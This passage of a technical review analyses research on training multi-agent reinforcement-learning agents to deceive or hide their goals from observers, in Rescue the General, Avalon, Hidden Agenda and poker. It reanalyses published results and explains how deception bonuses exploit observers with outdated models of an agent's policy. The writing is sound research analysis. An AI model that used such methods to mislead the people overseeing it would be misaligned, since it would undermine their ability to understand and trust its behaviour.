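Aitchison and colleagues do not mention this limit, but the general result appears in *Bayesian inference does not lead you astray... on average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014), which states that the expected logarithm of a Bayesian's belief in the truth never falls below its starting value. A single observation can still lower that belief. In the paper's example, Alice thinks there is a 0.1 chance that a die is loaded to show a five more often. It is loaded, and comes up five with probability 0.2 instead of one in six.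 Four times out of five she sees another number and lowers her belief to 0.096, but a five raises it to 0.118. On average her belief rises slightly, to 0.1006. A deception bonus calculated for these throws would be positive 80% of the time but average about -0.003.

The average can be positive only if the observer is wrong about the policy. If red changes its policy to approach with probability 0.1 and blue doesn't notice, red expects 0.1 × (-0.51) + 0.9 × 0.47 = +0.37 per action. The table compares an observer that still believes in the old policy with one that knows the new one.

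| Red's actual probability of approaching | Expected bonus if blue still assumes 0.6 | Expected bonus if blue knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | -0.12 | -0.12 |
| 0.3 (same as blue soldiers) | +0.18 | 0 |
| 0.1 | +0.37 | -0.08 |
| 0 | +0.47 | -0.27 |

Against the outdated observer, red earns more reward by exaggerating a blue soldier's behaviour than by imitating it, so it avoids the general more than any real blue soldier would. Once blue learns this behaviour, the exaggeration identifies the soldier as red, and a red soldier that never approaches the general does worse than one that never changed its behaviour.

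In general, if q is red's actual policy and p is the red policy that the observer assumes, the expected bonus is KL(q ‖ p) - KL(q ‖ π̄), where π̄ is the average soldier's policy under the observer's assumptions. The bonus is positive on average when red's actual behaviour is closer to what the observer expects of an average soldier than to what it expects of a red one.

Red can earn a positive expected bonus even when the observer's average belief rises. Against the outdated observer, the expected bonus is positive if red approaches less than 48% of the time, but the average belief falls only if red approaches less than 36% of the time, as calculated earlier. At 42%, the expected bonus is +0.06 while the average belief rises from 0.2 to 0.2125. The logarithm puts extra weight on the occasions when blue becomes more confident that red is innocent, so these can outweigh larger rises in suspicion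 at other times.

These results imply that if red's raw bonus averages well above zero over many training games, then blue's model of the policies is wrong or out of date, blue doesn't update as a Bayesian would, or red's estimates of blue are wrong. Aitchison and colleagues' red soldiers learned to collect large bonuses, so at least one of these must have been true.

### Hiding information instead

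If both roles earned the bonus and the observer knew both policies, the expected bonus would be -0.118 for red and -0.008 for blue. Weighted by the observer's belief in each role, the average is 0.2 × (-0.118) + 0.8 × (-0.008) = -0.030. This is the negative of the mutual information between action and role, which measures how much the observer can expect to learn about the role by seeing the action. The observer's initial uncertainty about the role is 0.50 in the same units, so a single action removes about 6% of it on average.

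Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, had already used mutual information to train agents to hide or reveal their goals. In their setting, Alice knows which of several goals is worth reaching and Bob has to work it out by watching her. She trains alone, without Bob or any model of him, to maximise

E[r] + β × I(A; G | S)

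where E[r] is her expected reward and I(A; G | S) is the mutual information between her action and her goal, given the state. If Bob is a friend, β is positive and Alice learns to act in ways that reveal her goal. If he is a rival, β is negative and she learns to hide it.

To estimate the information, the training algorithm averages Alice's policies over all the goals, weighted by how common each goal is. Strouse and colleagues call this average the base policy and describe it as her habit when she has no particular goal in mind. At each step, the algorithm adds β times the KL divergence between her current policy and the base policy to her reward. With a negative β, this term is the expected BBM bonus against an observer who knows her policies but hasn't yet learned anything about her current goal. They also mention a method by Teh and colleagues for transferring skills between tasks, which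 estimates the divergence from the one action the agent took. Estimating it this way makes the term even closer to -log ρ.

Because the base policy always comes from Alice's current behaviour, she cannot gain reward by exploiting Bob's outdated beliefs about her. With a negative β, the information term is at most zero, which it reaches when she acts the same way whatever her goal. She therefore learns to conceal her goal, whereas a BBM agent can also learn to mislead. Alice's task is easier than red's in one respect, because she controls the policy for every goal and can change them all until they match. Red can only make its own behaviour more like blue's, and blue soldiers have their own reasons to be recognisable.

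Aitchison and colleagues say that their method differs because it puts deception into the reward, which lets agents take future opportunities to deceive into account. Strouse and colleagues' algorithm is similar in this respect, because it also adds its information term to the reward at every step and maximises the sum, which leads Alice towards states where she can hide her goal later. It has an additional term that directly adjusts how much she reveals in the present state.

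They also consider the mutual information between goals and states, for observers who can see where someone is but not what they are doing. A blue soldier who finds a red soldier beside the general learns something even without seeing him walk there. The algorithm for this version has to count how often Alice visits each state under each goal, which would be hard in a game as large as Rescue the General.

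When either kind of mutual information is zero, no observer can guess the goal better than chance from that source alone. Unlike BBM's bonus, a penalty on information therefore doesn't depend on a correct model of the observer. But the penalty may lead Alice to give up reward to hide things that Bob would never have noticed.

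## What deception bonuses did in experiments

Strouse and colleagues tested their information penalty in two small games, and it helped Alice beat Bob in both. After training Alice, they froze her policy and trained Bob to compete against her, which gave him plenty of time to learn how she behaves.

The first game uses a five-by-five grid. One top corner is worth 1 point and the other −1, and only Alice knows which is which. With the penalty, she learned to walk straight up and turn towards her corner only when waiting longer would have lengthened the trip. With a reward for revealing her goal, she set off to the left or right at once. Hiding her goal did not lengthen her trip, because many routes to the corner are equally short. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she revealed it, and hiding raised the share of races she won by a similar amount. An Alice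 with neither incentive gave results in between. The researchers trained five Alices for each condition and ten Bobs for each Alice, and reported only the best Bob, so weak opponents do not explain the difference.

In the second game, Alice has to take a longer route to hide her goal. The goals are now doors, and a player can carry only one key. Alice and Bob each have a separate key for each door, and Alice can also fetch a master key that opens both. Bob starts nearer the doors. When Alice picked up an ordinary key, Bob could see where she was going, and he beat or tied her in nearly every game. Without the penalty, she never took the master key, because the longer route only slowed her down during solo training. With a penalty ten times as strong as in the first game, she learned to take the master key in about half of the training runs. In games against the Alices from those runs, Bob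 won or tied far less than half the time.

### Rescue the General with and without the bonus

Aitchison and colleagues tried BBM in a much harder setting, where six soldiers learn at the same time. They did eight training runs of 300 million interactions each. In four runs, red earned the deception bonus with a weight α of 0.5. In the other four, α was 0, so red learned only from the game's score.

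| | Red without the bonus | Red with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Blue's average probability for the true roles | 0.707 ± 0.07 | 0.617 ± 0.08 |
| Red's average score | -8.71 ± 0.04 | -7.21 ± 0.58 |

Red lost most of its games with or without the deception bonus. It scored -10 points for a rescue, +5 for a timeout and +10 for a kill, so its average of -8.71 without the bonus means that blue rescued the general in 91% to 94% of games, depending on how the remaining games divide between timeouts and kills. With the bonus, blue rescued the general in 81% to 86% of games. The deceptive red soldier therefore avoided defeat about twice as often, though still in fewer than one game in five.

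The gain of 1.5 points is at least 2.6 times its standard error, so it is the more reliable of the two results. The margin of 0.04 for red without the bonus is puzzlingly small, because with results this lopsided, chance alone would shift a run's average over 128 games by about 0.4. Either the four runs agreed by luck or each score comes from more than one round of testing.

The effect on blue's beliefs is less certain. The two averages differ by 0.09, which is between 0.8 and 1.7 standard errors depending on how one reads the margins. The averages also cover blue's predictions about every player, so a fall could come partly from mistakes about the lumberjack or other blue soldiers. Successful deception would naturally cause such mistakes, since blue has to suspect somebody else if it doesn't suspect red, but they could also have other causes.

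The two measurements also come from different games. Blue's role predictions are from training, against the red soldiers it had learned alongside, while red's scores are from cross-play against opponents from all eight runs. Half of those opponents had never trained against a red soldier with a deception bonus. The earlier calculations showed that a deceiver does best against an observer with an outdated idea of its policy, so some of red's extra points may have come from its opponents' unfamiliarity with its policy. Comparing red's scores against blue teams that had and had not trained against the bonus would show how much.

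It is also unclear how the bonus helped. Blue may have trusted red and led it to the general, or failed to shoot red when it should have. But a bonus for looking innocent may also lead red to keep its distance and survive to interfere late in the game, without anyone holding a false belief. A third group of runs, with a bonus of similar size for something like staying out of sight, would have helped separate deception from caution.

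Red did not learn to deceive without the bonus, even though deception is useful in the game. Training was apparently too short for red to connect creating a false impression with a better result much later in the game. The bonus rewards red immediately for the deceptive action, which is the main practical argument for using one.

Green became deceptive without any bonus. This is harder to explain, because green, the lumberjack, has no stake in whether the general survives. It benefits if blue does not mistake it for red and shoot it, but being recognised as a lumberjack would protect it as well as passing for blue would. Its deceptive behaviour may be a by-product of how it moves when searching for trees. If so, an agent can mislead observers without gaining from their mistake.

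### Did blue do worse than with no observations?

Aitchison and colleagues go further and report that blue's predictions against deceptive red soldiers were worse than those of a player who had observed nothing, whose average probability they give as 0.659. If so, blue would have done better to ignore its observations and guess from the number of soldiers on each team.

The reported margin does not support this. It runs from 0.537 to 0.697, and 0.659 lies well inside it.

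The baseline itself is also doubtful. A blue soldier knows its own role, so it gives that role probability 1. Head counts alone give each of the other five players a probability of 0.6 of being blue, 0.2 of being green and 0.2 of being red, so the probabilities it assigns to the true roles are 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Their arithmetic mean is 0.53. Their geometric mean, which one gets by multiplying all six and taking the sixth root, is

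(1 × 0.6<sup>3</sup> × 0.2<sup>2</sup>)<sup>1/6</sup> = 0.45

The geometric mean is a natural choice because the network trains on the logarithms of these probabilities, but neither mean is close to 0.659.

Aitchison and colleagues do not explain how they got their figure. One calculation reproduces it to three decimal places:

(1 × 0.8<sup>4</sup> × 0.2)<sup>1/6</sup> = 0.659

This baseline would be right for a game with five blue soldiers and one red, like the simplified version used earlier to introduce Bayes' rule, or if blue only had to say whether each player is red. In both cases, a blue soldier gives each of the four other innocent players a 0.8 probability of being innocent and the red player a 0.2 probability of being red. But the main scenario includes a lumberjack, and the network predicts which of three roles each player has.

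The missing players in training do not fully account for the difference. Half the training games started with one soldier fewer, which makes the roles easier to guess. But even if blue always knew which team was short, the geometric mean, averaged over full and reduced games, would rise only to about 0.51 and the arithmetic mean to about 0.58, both well below 0.659.

What the result means therefore depends on what the researchers measured:

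| Blue's task | Geometric mean without observations | Arithmetic mean without observations |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether each player is red, green or blue | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Say whether each player is red or not | 0.66 | 0.73 |

If 0.617 is an average over three-way predictions, blue predicted better than it would have from head counts, even against deceptive soldiers, and the claim is wrong. The bonus may have made blue's observations less useful, but they still helped. Blue's knowledge of red's policy may also have been less out of date than the comparison with 0.659 suggests.

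If 0.617 refers to whether a soldier is red or not red, the baseline is correct and the result is more dramatic. If blue spreads its remaining suspicion evenly over the four innocent strangers, a geometric mean of 0.707 corresponds to a probability of 0.28 for the red soldier, and 0.617 corresponds to 0.14. Blue would start at 0.2, then grow more suspicious of an ordinary red soldier and less suspicious of a deceptive one. A successful deception bonus should produce this pattern, but the margins of error are too wide to establish it.

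The paper does not settle which reading is right, but it should be possible to find out, because Aitchison and colleagues published their code with a script for reproducing the results.

### BBM against plain PPO

Sane and colleagues later used BBM as a baseline for their own method, D-BOS, and compared both with PPO trained on the game's reward alone. BBM did worse than PPO in all three of their games. The last column of the table shows each gap divided by its standard error.

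| Game | What the figures measure | PPO | BBM | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue the General | Red's win rate | 0.101 ± 0.042 | 0.047 ± 0.011 | 1.2 |
| Avalon | The Spy's win rate | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 0.243 ± 0.098 | 1.0 |
| CoinGame | Red's return | -4.960 ± 0.147 | -5.307 ± 0.285 | 1.1 |

Sane and colleagues call the harm in the first two games consistent and take it as proof that a fixed deception objective is brittle. The data are too limited to prove this. Gaps of about one standard error often arise by chance, and with three runs per method, a gap would need to be nearly three standard errors to pass the usual 5% test. That all three gaps point the same way is some evidence of harm, but if the bonus made no difference, PPO would still come out ahead in all three games one time in eight.

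The separate runs in Avalon give a better idea of what happened:

| Run | PPO | BBM |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Second | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.14 |

BBM produced the best and the two worst of these six results. Its average is lower and, more obviously, it was much less reliable. Three runs are too few to tell whether the good one was a fluke or whether BBM finds a useful way of deceiving in, say, a third of attempts.

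The results in Rescue the General need careful reading because red's performance collapsed late in training. Each run lasted 150 million interactions, half as long as in the 2022 study. Sane and colleagues describe a characteristic drop at around 120 million, after which blue wins nearly every game, whichever method red uses. They took the final win rates, 4.7% and 10.1%, after that drop.

The weight of the BBM bonus in each game may matter too. Sane and colleagues set it to 0.5 in all three games, a value Aitchison and colleagues had chosen to suit the rewards in Rescue the General. It may not suit Avalon, where each mission is worth 1 point and the whole game another 10, or CoinGame, where a coin is worth 1. For Avalon, Sane and colleagues checked the value in quick validation runs and found it was the best stable choice.

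### Why the two studies disagree

The deception bonus improved red's results in Rescue the General in the 2022 study, but red did worse with it in the 2026 study. Chance could explain the difference, given how uncertain the later result is, though the studies also measured different things.

The 2022 score gives red 5 points for a timeout. Sane and colleagues report a win rate, and in their version of the game red wins only by killing the general. Hiding until time runs out would therefore raise red's score but not its win rate. For example, a red soldier that kills the general in 10.1% of games and loses the rest has an average score of -7.98. A soldier that kills him in only 4.7% of games but hides until time runs out in another 10%, a figure invented for this example, has a better average of -7.56 with less than half as many wins. Both results could plausibly be true for this reason, since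 the earlier comparison of a kill with a timeout showed that the bonus can make hiding more attractive than attacking.

The opponents also differed. In cross-play, red met some blue teams that had never encountered a deceptive red soldier. Sane and colleagues tested each red soldier against frozen copies of opponents that had trained alongside it and had time to adapt. A trick that works on opponents that have never seen it may help little against those that have seen it thousands of times.

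Sane and colleagues attribute BBM's poor results to the "artificial caution" of an agent that minimises the update ratio at every step, which they say observers easily detect through second-order reasoning. This could happen in principle, since exaggerated innocence gives red away once blue has learned to expect it. Blue would need only Bayes' rule and an up-to-date estimate of red's policy, not second-order reasoning.

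But they report no test of it. A direct test would compare the probability observers assign to the actor's true role when it trains with BBM and with PPO. That probability should be higher with BBM if caution reveals the agent's role, and lower or unchanged, with the agent still losing more often, if the bonus merely distracts it from winning. The role predictions from 2022 favour distraction, since blue was, if anything, worse at identifying players when red earned the bonus. But those predictions come from different training runs, where the same bonus may have had different effects.

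Distraction is also a likelier explanation than detection in CoinGame. A blue player earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, whether red is altruistic or selfish, and red loses 2 points whenever blue takes a red coin. Knowing red's role might help blue guess which coin red will go for, but it does not change what any coin is worth to blue. Red's return therefore depends little on whether blue recognises its role or is misled about it. If BBM did lower red's return in this game, the likelier reason is that red spent some of its 30 moves earning the bonus instead of collecting coins.

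### Rewarding accurate predictions of beliefs

BBM specifies the direction in which an agent should push other players' beliefs. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) instead rewarded an agent for accurately predicting what the others believe, without specifying a direction in which to push those beliefs.

One experiment tested a deception bonus in a variant of the physical deception task that Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017. A team of green agents and one red adversary move around a flat space with two landmarks, one of which is the target. The green team earns more when one of its members is close to the target and the adversary is far from it. The adversary wants to reach the target quickly and loses points if it reaches the wrong landmark. No agent is told which landmark is the target, but each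 green agent receives a number based on the team's distances to it. The adversary doesn't receive this number and has to watch where the green agents go.

Part of each agent's network produces explicit beliefs, such as the probability that the left landmark is the target. This part learns by comparison with the truth and with nothing else. The task reward cannot alter it, so an agent cannot gain by making its own stated beliefs false. The agent also predicts the beliefs of every agent in the game, and its total reward is

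r = r<sub>task</sub> - λ × (1/K) Σ<sub>i</sub> CE(B<sub>i</sub>, b<sup>(i)</sup>)

Here K is the number of agents, b<sup>(i)</sup> is what agent i believes, B<sub>i</sub> is the prediction of that belief, and λ sets the strength of the extra reward. CE is cross-entropy, which is large when the prediction gives little probability to what the other agent thinks likely. Squared error replaces it for beliefs about continuous quantities. Oguntola and colleagues call this second-order belief prediction, but predicting where someone else thinks the target is requires only first-order theory of mind in the sense used so far, because the belief is about the world and not about the predictor's mind.

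A few values show what the formula rewards. They treat the other agent's full set of probabilities as the thing to predict:

| Adversary's belief that the target is on the left | Green agent's prediction of it | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.85 |

A perfect prediction incurs a larger penalty when the adversary is undecided than when it is confident. A green agent can therefore reduce the penalty either by predicting better or by creating situations in which the adversary is confident. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the adversary's belief is true. Any preference for a false belief has to come from the task reward, which improves when the adversary heads for the wrong landmark. The formula even penalizes keeping the adversary undecided for as long as possible, which is a useful kind of deception in this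 game.

Oguntola and colleagues trained the two sides alternately, freezing one while the other learned and swapping every 100,000 steps. They ran four versions, each with five random starting points:

| Version | Green team's reward | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|
| No belief predictions | 1.89 | -15.32 |
| Everyone predicts the facts, no extra reward | 2.21 | -15.17 |
| Extra reward for the green team | 2.76 | -17.78 |
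| Extra reward for the adversary | 1.64 | -14.01 |

Whichever side earned the extra reward did better, and its opponent did worse. When the green team earned it, the adversary scored 2.6 points lower than in the second version. If the variances in the paper are between runs, this difference is more than seven standard errors. The green team's gain of 0.55 points is less than two standard errors. The adversary gained 1.2 points from its extra reward, or about 3.4 standard errors. These results are for the best settings found, which tends to favor a method with an additional setting to tune. Oguntola and colleagues describe them as preliminary.

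The adversary's improvement probably has little to do with deception. The green agents have information about the target, so an adversary that learns to predict their beliefs also learns where the target is. With the extra reward, the adversary moved to a landmark more quickly and decisively.

The green team's behaviour looks more like deception. Each green agent drifted towards its own landmark with or without the extra reward, but with it the agents sometimes swapped landmarks during a game. A swap could mislead an adversary that was using their positions as evidence, or just leave it undecided. The adversary's network outputs its belief about the target at every step, so the researchers could have checked whether that belief became less accurate after a swap. However, they report only the rewards and a description of how the agents moved.

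## Deception that arises from the game's own reward

A player can gain by misleading others even if the game's score is its only reward. Poker players bluff because it wins them money, and in theory bluffing still wins money when their opponents know exactly how often they do it.

### Bluffing in equilibrium

Suppose two players are in the last round of betting, with 100 chips in the pot. The bettor's hand is equally likely to be a certain winner or a certain loser, and only the bettor knows which. The bettor can check, in which case the stronger hand takes the pot, or bet another 100 chips. If the bettor bets, the caller can fold and give up the pot, or match the bet and compare hands.

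A player who calls a bet either wins 200 chips (the pot and the bet) or loses 100, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. The bettor can produce this ratio by betting every winning hand and half of the losing ones. A bluff wins 100 chips if the other player folds and loses 100 otherwise, so bluffing breaks even if the other player calls half the time. When both players use these proportions, neither can gain by changing only their own, so the proportions are a Nash equilibrium.

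The table shows what happens at other rates of bluffing if the caller knows the rate and replies as well as possible:

| Share of losing hands the bettor bets | Share of bets that are bluffs | Caller's best reply | Chips the bettor wins on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Fold | 50 |
| 1/4 | 1/5 | Fold | 62.5 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | Either | 75 |
| 3/4 | 3/7 | Call | 62.5 |
| 1 | 1/2 | Call | 50 |

In equilibrium, bluffs earn nothing on average, but they lead the opponent to call half the time, so the bluffer earns more from winning hands.

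When the bettor bets, the caller's estimate of the probability that the bettor has a losing hand falls from 0.5 to 0.333. This estimate is correct because a third of bets are bluffs, but when the bettor is bluffing, it has moved away from the truth. BBM's deception bonus would be +0.41 for a bluff and -0.69 for checking a losing hand, an average of -0.14. Betting every hand would raise the average to zero but reduce the bettor's winnings from 75 chips to 50, so the bettor earns more by hiding less.

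### Signalling games

The poker round is a signalling game in which the sender's private type is their hand. In a separating equilibrium, each type acts differently, so the receiver learns the type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types act alike. The poker equilibrium is semi-pooling, because a check reveals a losing hand but a bet leaves the receiver unsure. In all three kinds of equilibrium, the receiver has correct beliefs about how each type behaves.

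*Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005) gives an example based on the popular belief that liars avoid eye contact. Some speakers are manipulative and slightly dislike eye contact, while the others slightly enjoy it. A listener will do a speaker a favour if she is confident enough that he is not manipulative. Suppose half of all speakers are manipulative, and she requires a probability of 0.7 that he is not.

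A separating equilibrium is impossible. If only honest speakers made eye contact, the listener would trust everyone who did, and manipulators would put up with the discomfort to get the favour. A pooling equilibrium is also impossible. If everyone made eye contact, it would carry no information, so the listener would refuse the favour and manipulators would stop making eye contact. That leaves a semi-pooling equilibrium, in which manipulators make eye contact 43% of the time. This brings the listener's belief to exactly 0.7, and she grants the favour just often enough to make up for the discomfort.

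Ettinger and Jehiel think this misses the essence of deception, because the listener draws the right inference and the manipulators gain nothing from eye contact. In the poker round, the possibility of a bluff makes the bettor 25 chips better off, so the second objection doesn't apply. The first still does, because the caller's beliefs are right on average however cleverly the bettor plays.

### Observers who know only averages

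Suppose instead that the listener knows how often each kind of speaker makes eye contact overall, but not how this depends on the situation. In most conversations the speaker has nothing to gain, and manipulators look away. Say that a favour is at stake in 20% of conversations, and that everyone makes eye contact in those. Manipulators then make eye contact 20% of the time overall and honest speakers always do, so the listener's belief that a speaker who looks at her is honest rises to

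0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.83

The listener grants the favour, but her belief should be 0.5, because manipulators also make eye contact when a favour is at stake. The trick works only if favours are at stake in no more than 43% of conversations. Above that, manipulators would make eye contact so often that her belief would stay below 0.7.

*A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) builds a general theory on mistakes of this kind. A player sorts the situations in which the opponent acts into analogy classes, and knows only the opponent's average behaviour in each class. In equilibrium, these averages are correct, players use them in Bayes' rule to infer the opponent's type, and everyone plays as well as possible given the resulting beliefs. A player deceives by choosing actions to manipulate the opponent's beliefs and exploit the mistaken inferences. *Analogy based expectation equilibrium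 and related concepts* (2026) broadens the classes so that they can also group different players or types.

Social psychologists call the listener's mistake the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to underestimate how much a person's behaviour depends on the situation.

One of Ettinger and Jehiel's examples is a game of two rounds between Row and Column. Column pays Row the amount shown:

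| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays U | 5 | 3 |
| Row plays D | 0 | 7 |

Row is equally likely to be rational or coarse. A rational Row knows Column's strategy exactly. A coarse Row knows only that Column plays L and R equally often over the two rounds, so he expects 4 from U and 3.5 from D, and plays U both times. Column knows how each type behaves on average but not how that behaviour changes between rounds.

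In the equilibrium, a rational Row plays U and then D. Column therefore knows, correctly, that rational players choose U half the time and coarse ones always do. After seeing U in the first round, she concludes that Row is coarse with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.667. In fact both types open with U, so the probability should still be 0.5. Her choices follow from her estimates:

| | Her probability for U | Loss she expects from L | Loss she expects from R | Real probability of U | Real average loss from L | Real average loss from R |
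|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.75 | 3.75 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Second round, after U | 0.83 | 4.17 | 3.67 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

Column plays L and then R, which is the worse choice each time. The rational Row gets 5 + 7 = 12 and the coarse one 5 + 3 = 8, so Column loses 10 on average. She could have limited her average loss to 7.78, whatever Row did, by playing L with probability 4/9 in both rounds. A rational Row who opened with D would get at most 5 in total, compared with 12 from looking coarse.

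When Row is rational, the probability Column assigns to that fact falls from 0.5 to 0.333, as the caller's did when the bettor bluffed. The caller's 0.333 was accurate because a third of the bets in the poker game were bluffs, but Column's is too low because half the players who open with U are rational. A rational Row would earn a deception bonus of +0.41 every time, which is possible only because Column is wrong about Row's policy in the first round.

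The theory's main application is a house sale. A seller asking a high price admits to a small fault in the heating and then claims that another buyer is interested. Suppose that half of sellers are honest, 40% of houses have a fault, and 20% of sellers of either kind ask a high price. Dishonest sellers admit to a fault whenever the price is high and never otherwise. Overall, honest sellers make such admissions twice as often, so a buyer who knows only the averages gives this seller a 0.67 probability of being honest. Among sellers asking a high price, the right figure after an admission is 0.29. (The numbers are invented, but the reversal is Ettinger and Jehiel's point.)

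A Column who kept track of her losses would notice that something was wrong, since she expects to lose only about 7.1 per game. Ettinger and Jehiel avoid this problem by assuming a large population in which each player plays once and leaves, and newcomers learn from summary records. Agents in co-training, however, play an enormous number of games and learn from their losses. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, offer another reason why players who are easy to deceive might persist. If sophistication has disadvantages, a stable population can contain players with different levels of it.

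### An experiment with people

Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, looked for this behaviour in the laboratory. In each of 20 periods, a sender sees a 0 or a 1 and reports it, truthfully or not. A receiver guesses any number from 0 to 1, then learns the truth. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, and human senders earn more when the guesses are wrong. The fifth period counts five times as much as any other. In the main version, one sender in five is a machine that always tells the truth. Human senders have to lie about half the time but can choose when, and receivers know the overall rate.

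A receiver who assumes that humans lie half the time in every period is easy to fool. After four true reports, she believes the sender is a machine with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5<sup>4</sup>) = 0.8, and she believes the fifth report with probability 0.9. A human sender should therefore tell the truth four times and then lie.

About 27% of senders did this. Receivers trusted them too much in the fifth period, and these senders earned more than the other human senders. In the standard equilibrium, every tactic that senders use should earn the same. It also predicts more of these late lies when the fifth period counts for more or when there are more machines, but neither change made much difference. The published version, *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), put the share at roughly 25% across several variants.

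Their explanation is that three-quarters of the participants reasoned coarsely. People behaved much the same when senders could lie as often as they liked, which suggests that telling receivers the overall rate of lying did not cause the coarse reasoning. The theory is less accurate for a version that ended right after the fifth period, where only 5% of senders used the tactic. There was also some sign of learning, as behaviour began to change after the first two games when receivers knew that human senders wanted them to guess wrong.

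### Hidden Agenda

In *Hidden Agenda*, researchers at DeepMind and Harvard trained agents on a game inspired by Among Us (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022). Four Crewmates collect fuel cells and carry them to the middle of a spaceship. One Impostor, who knows everyone's role, tries to freeze the Crewmates with a short-range beam. A vote begins every 200 steps, or as soon as a Crewmate outside the beam's range sees the Impostor fire it. Players can change their votes for 25 steps but cannot talk. Anyone who receives at least half of the final votes goes to jail for the rest of the game. The Crewmates win by delivering enough fuel or jailing the Impostor, and the Impostor wins once only one Crewmate is still free.

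No reward in the game depends on what anyone believes. Each player gets 4 points for a win and -4 for a loss. Smaller rewards encourage useful actions, such as 0.25 for picking up a fuel cell and 1 for freezing a Crewmate.

The same agent played the Impostor in every game, so it had to avoid suspicious actions and any habit that would distinguish it from the other four. The agents also had an extra output, trained on the true roles, that predicted who the Impostor was. Of ten training runs of a billion steps, five ended with the Impostor usually winning by freezing people, three with the Crewmates usually winning by voting, and two with the Crewmates usually winning by delivering fuel. With a standard agent that lacked the role predictions, the Impostor came to dominate in all ten runs, since it has little need to deceive Crewmates who cannot identify it.

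In some runs the Impostor learned to freeze only Crewmates who were alone. This is concealment, since it keeps witnesses from seeing the evidence. It is less clear whether the Impostor also learned to create false beliefs. In one recorded game, it stayed close to the pink Crewmate, fired at it and missed. The others could not tell which of the two had fired, and they jailed pink. The Impostor then fired at the green Crewmate and missed again. Green voted against it from the start of the next vote, and the Impostor lost. The wrong verdict on pink helped the Impostor, but it resulted from a failed attack and does not look planned.

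The Crewmates' predictions are indirect evidence of deception. The predictions improved early in the runs that the Crewmates went on to win, but by the end of training they were about equally accurate in every group of runs. Kopparapu and colleagues suggest that the Impostor had become better at its role. The Impostor could have this effect by staying out of sight, without actively misleading anyone.

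### D-BOS

In the 2022 experiments with Rescue the General, the red team did not learn to deceive without a bonus. D-BOS also has no bonus, but it calculates how the actor's policy affects observers' beliefs and uses the game's reward to learn which beliefs are worth causing.

Sane and colleagues first rewrite Bayes' rule as

b<sub>t+1</sub> = softmax(ℓ<sub>t</sub> + log b<sub>t</sub>)

Here b<sub>t</sub> is the observer's belief about the actor's role, and ℓ<sub>t</sub> lists, for each role, the log probability of the observed action. Softmax raises e to the power of each number in a list and divides each result by their sum. In the running example, where a soldier approaches the general and the prior for red is 0.2, the two sums are -2.12 for red and -1.43 for blue. Raising e to these powers gives 0.12 and 0.24, and dividing by their sum, 0.36, gives 0.333 and 0.667, as before.

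This form is useful because its derivatives are simple. If b is the new belief in red, a small increase in ℓ for red raises b by b(1 - b) times that increase. The factor is 0.22 at a belief of 0.333 but only 0.01 at a belief of 0.01, so the actor has little influence over an observer who is nearly certain.

Training then repeats four steps:

1. The agents play with their current policies, and the program records the games.
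2. Starting from a moment in a recorded game, the program applies k updates to each observer's estimated belief, one for each of the actor's next k actions.
3. A network called the belief critic takes these beliefs and the actor's view at that point, and estimates how much game reward is still to come. It has learned to do this from the results of recorded games.
4. The program works out how a small change in the policy would alter the critic's estimate by altering the beliefs. It adds a push in the better direction to PPO's usual update.

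The fourth step keeps the recorded actions and changes only how observers would interpret them. If red's probability of approaching fell from 0.6 to 0.5 and blue knew this, an approach would leave blue's belief in red at 0.294 instead of 0.333. Wandering would look slightly more suspicious, leaving the belief at 0.152 instead of 0.125. The method assumes that observers learn of the new policy at once. A better policy also makes red take innocent-looking actions more often, but that benefit still has to come from PPO's ordinary learning.

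This calculation has a loophole. All the agents share one network, which takes the role as an input. The correction could therefore help red by making its blue opponents approach more often, so that an approach looks less suspicious. Sane and colleagues prevent this in some runs by applying the correction only to the actor's own role.

Because the critic learns from the game's score, D-BOS can favour hiding or revealing a role. A Spy may benefit if the Resistance trusts it, while an agent with a willing partner may benefit from being easy to recognise. The critic might also treat suspicion as valuable when the real advantage is position, because red soldiers close to the general are both more suspicious and more likely to win. Giving the critic the actor's view should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

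D-BOS is an opponent-shaping method. The best-known method of this kind is LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness). A LOLA agent predicts how its opponent's next training step will change the opponent's network, and accounts for that change in its own step. This usually requires second derivatives and a model of how the opponent learns. D-BOS applies the same idea to beliefs, which change during a game and take only a few numbers to describe. Sane and colleagues did not compare the two methods in their experiments because LOLA would have needed too much computation.

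Their argument that shaping beliefs amounts to shaping behaviour assumes that a rational observer mixes its responses to each role in proportion to its belief. A poker player who would always call a known bluff and always fold to a known winning hand would then call a third of the time when a third of bets are bluffs. A rational player instead always folds when less than a third of bets are bluffs and always calls when more than a third are. The player's behaviour still depends on belief, but it changes only at that threshold, so small changes usually have no effect, which limits methods based on them. Trained networks usually respond more smoothly.

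### How well D-BOS played

The table compares D-BOS with PPO trained on the game's reward alone. The actor uses either its own view or a separate estimate of each observer's view. The last column shows the gap between the two methods divided by its standard error.

| Game and measure | Version | D-BOS | PPO | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon, Spy's win rate | Estimated, k = 1 | 0.557 ± 0.048 | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 3.7 |
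| | Estimated, k = 3 | 0.507 ± 0.012 | | 4.8 |
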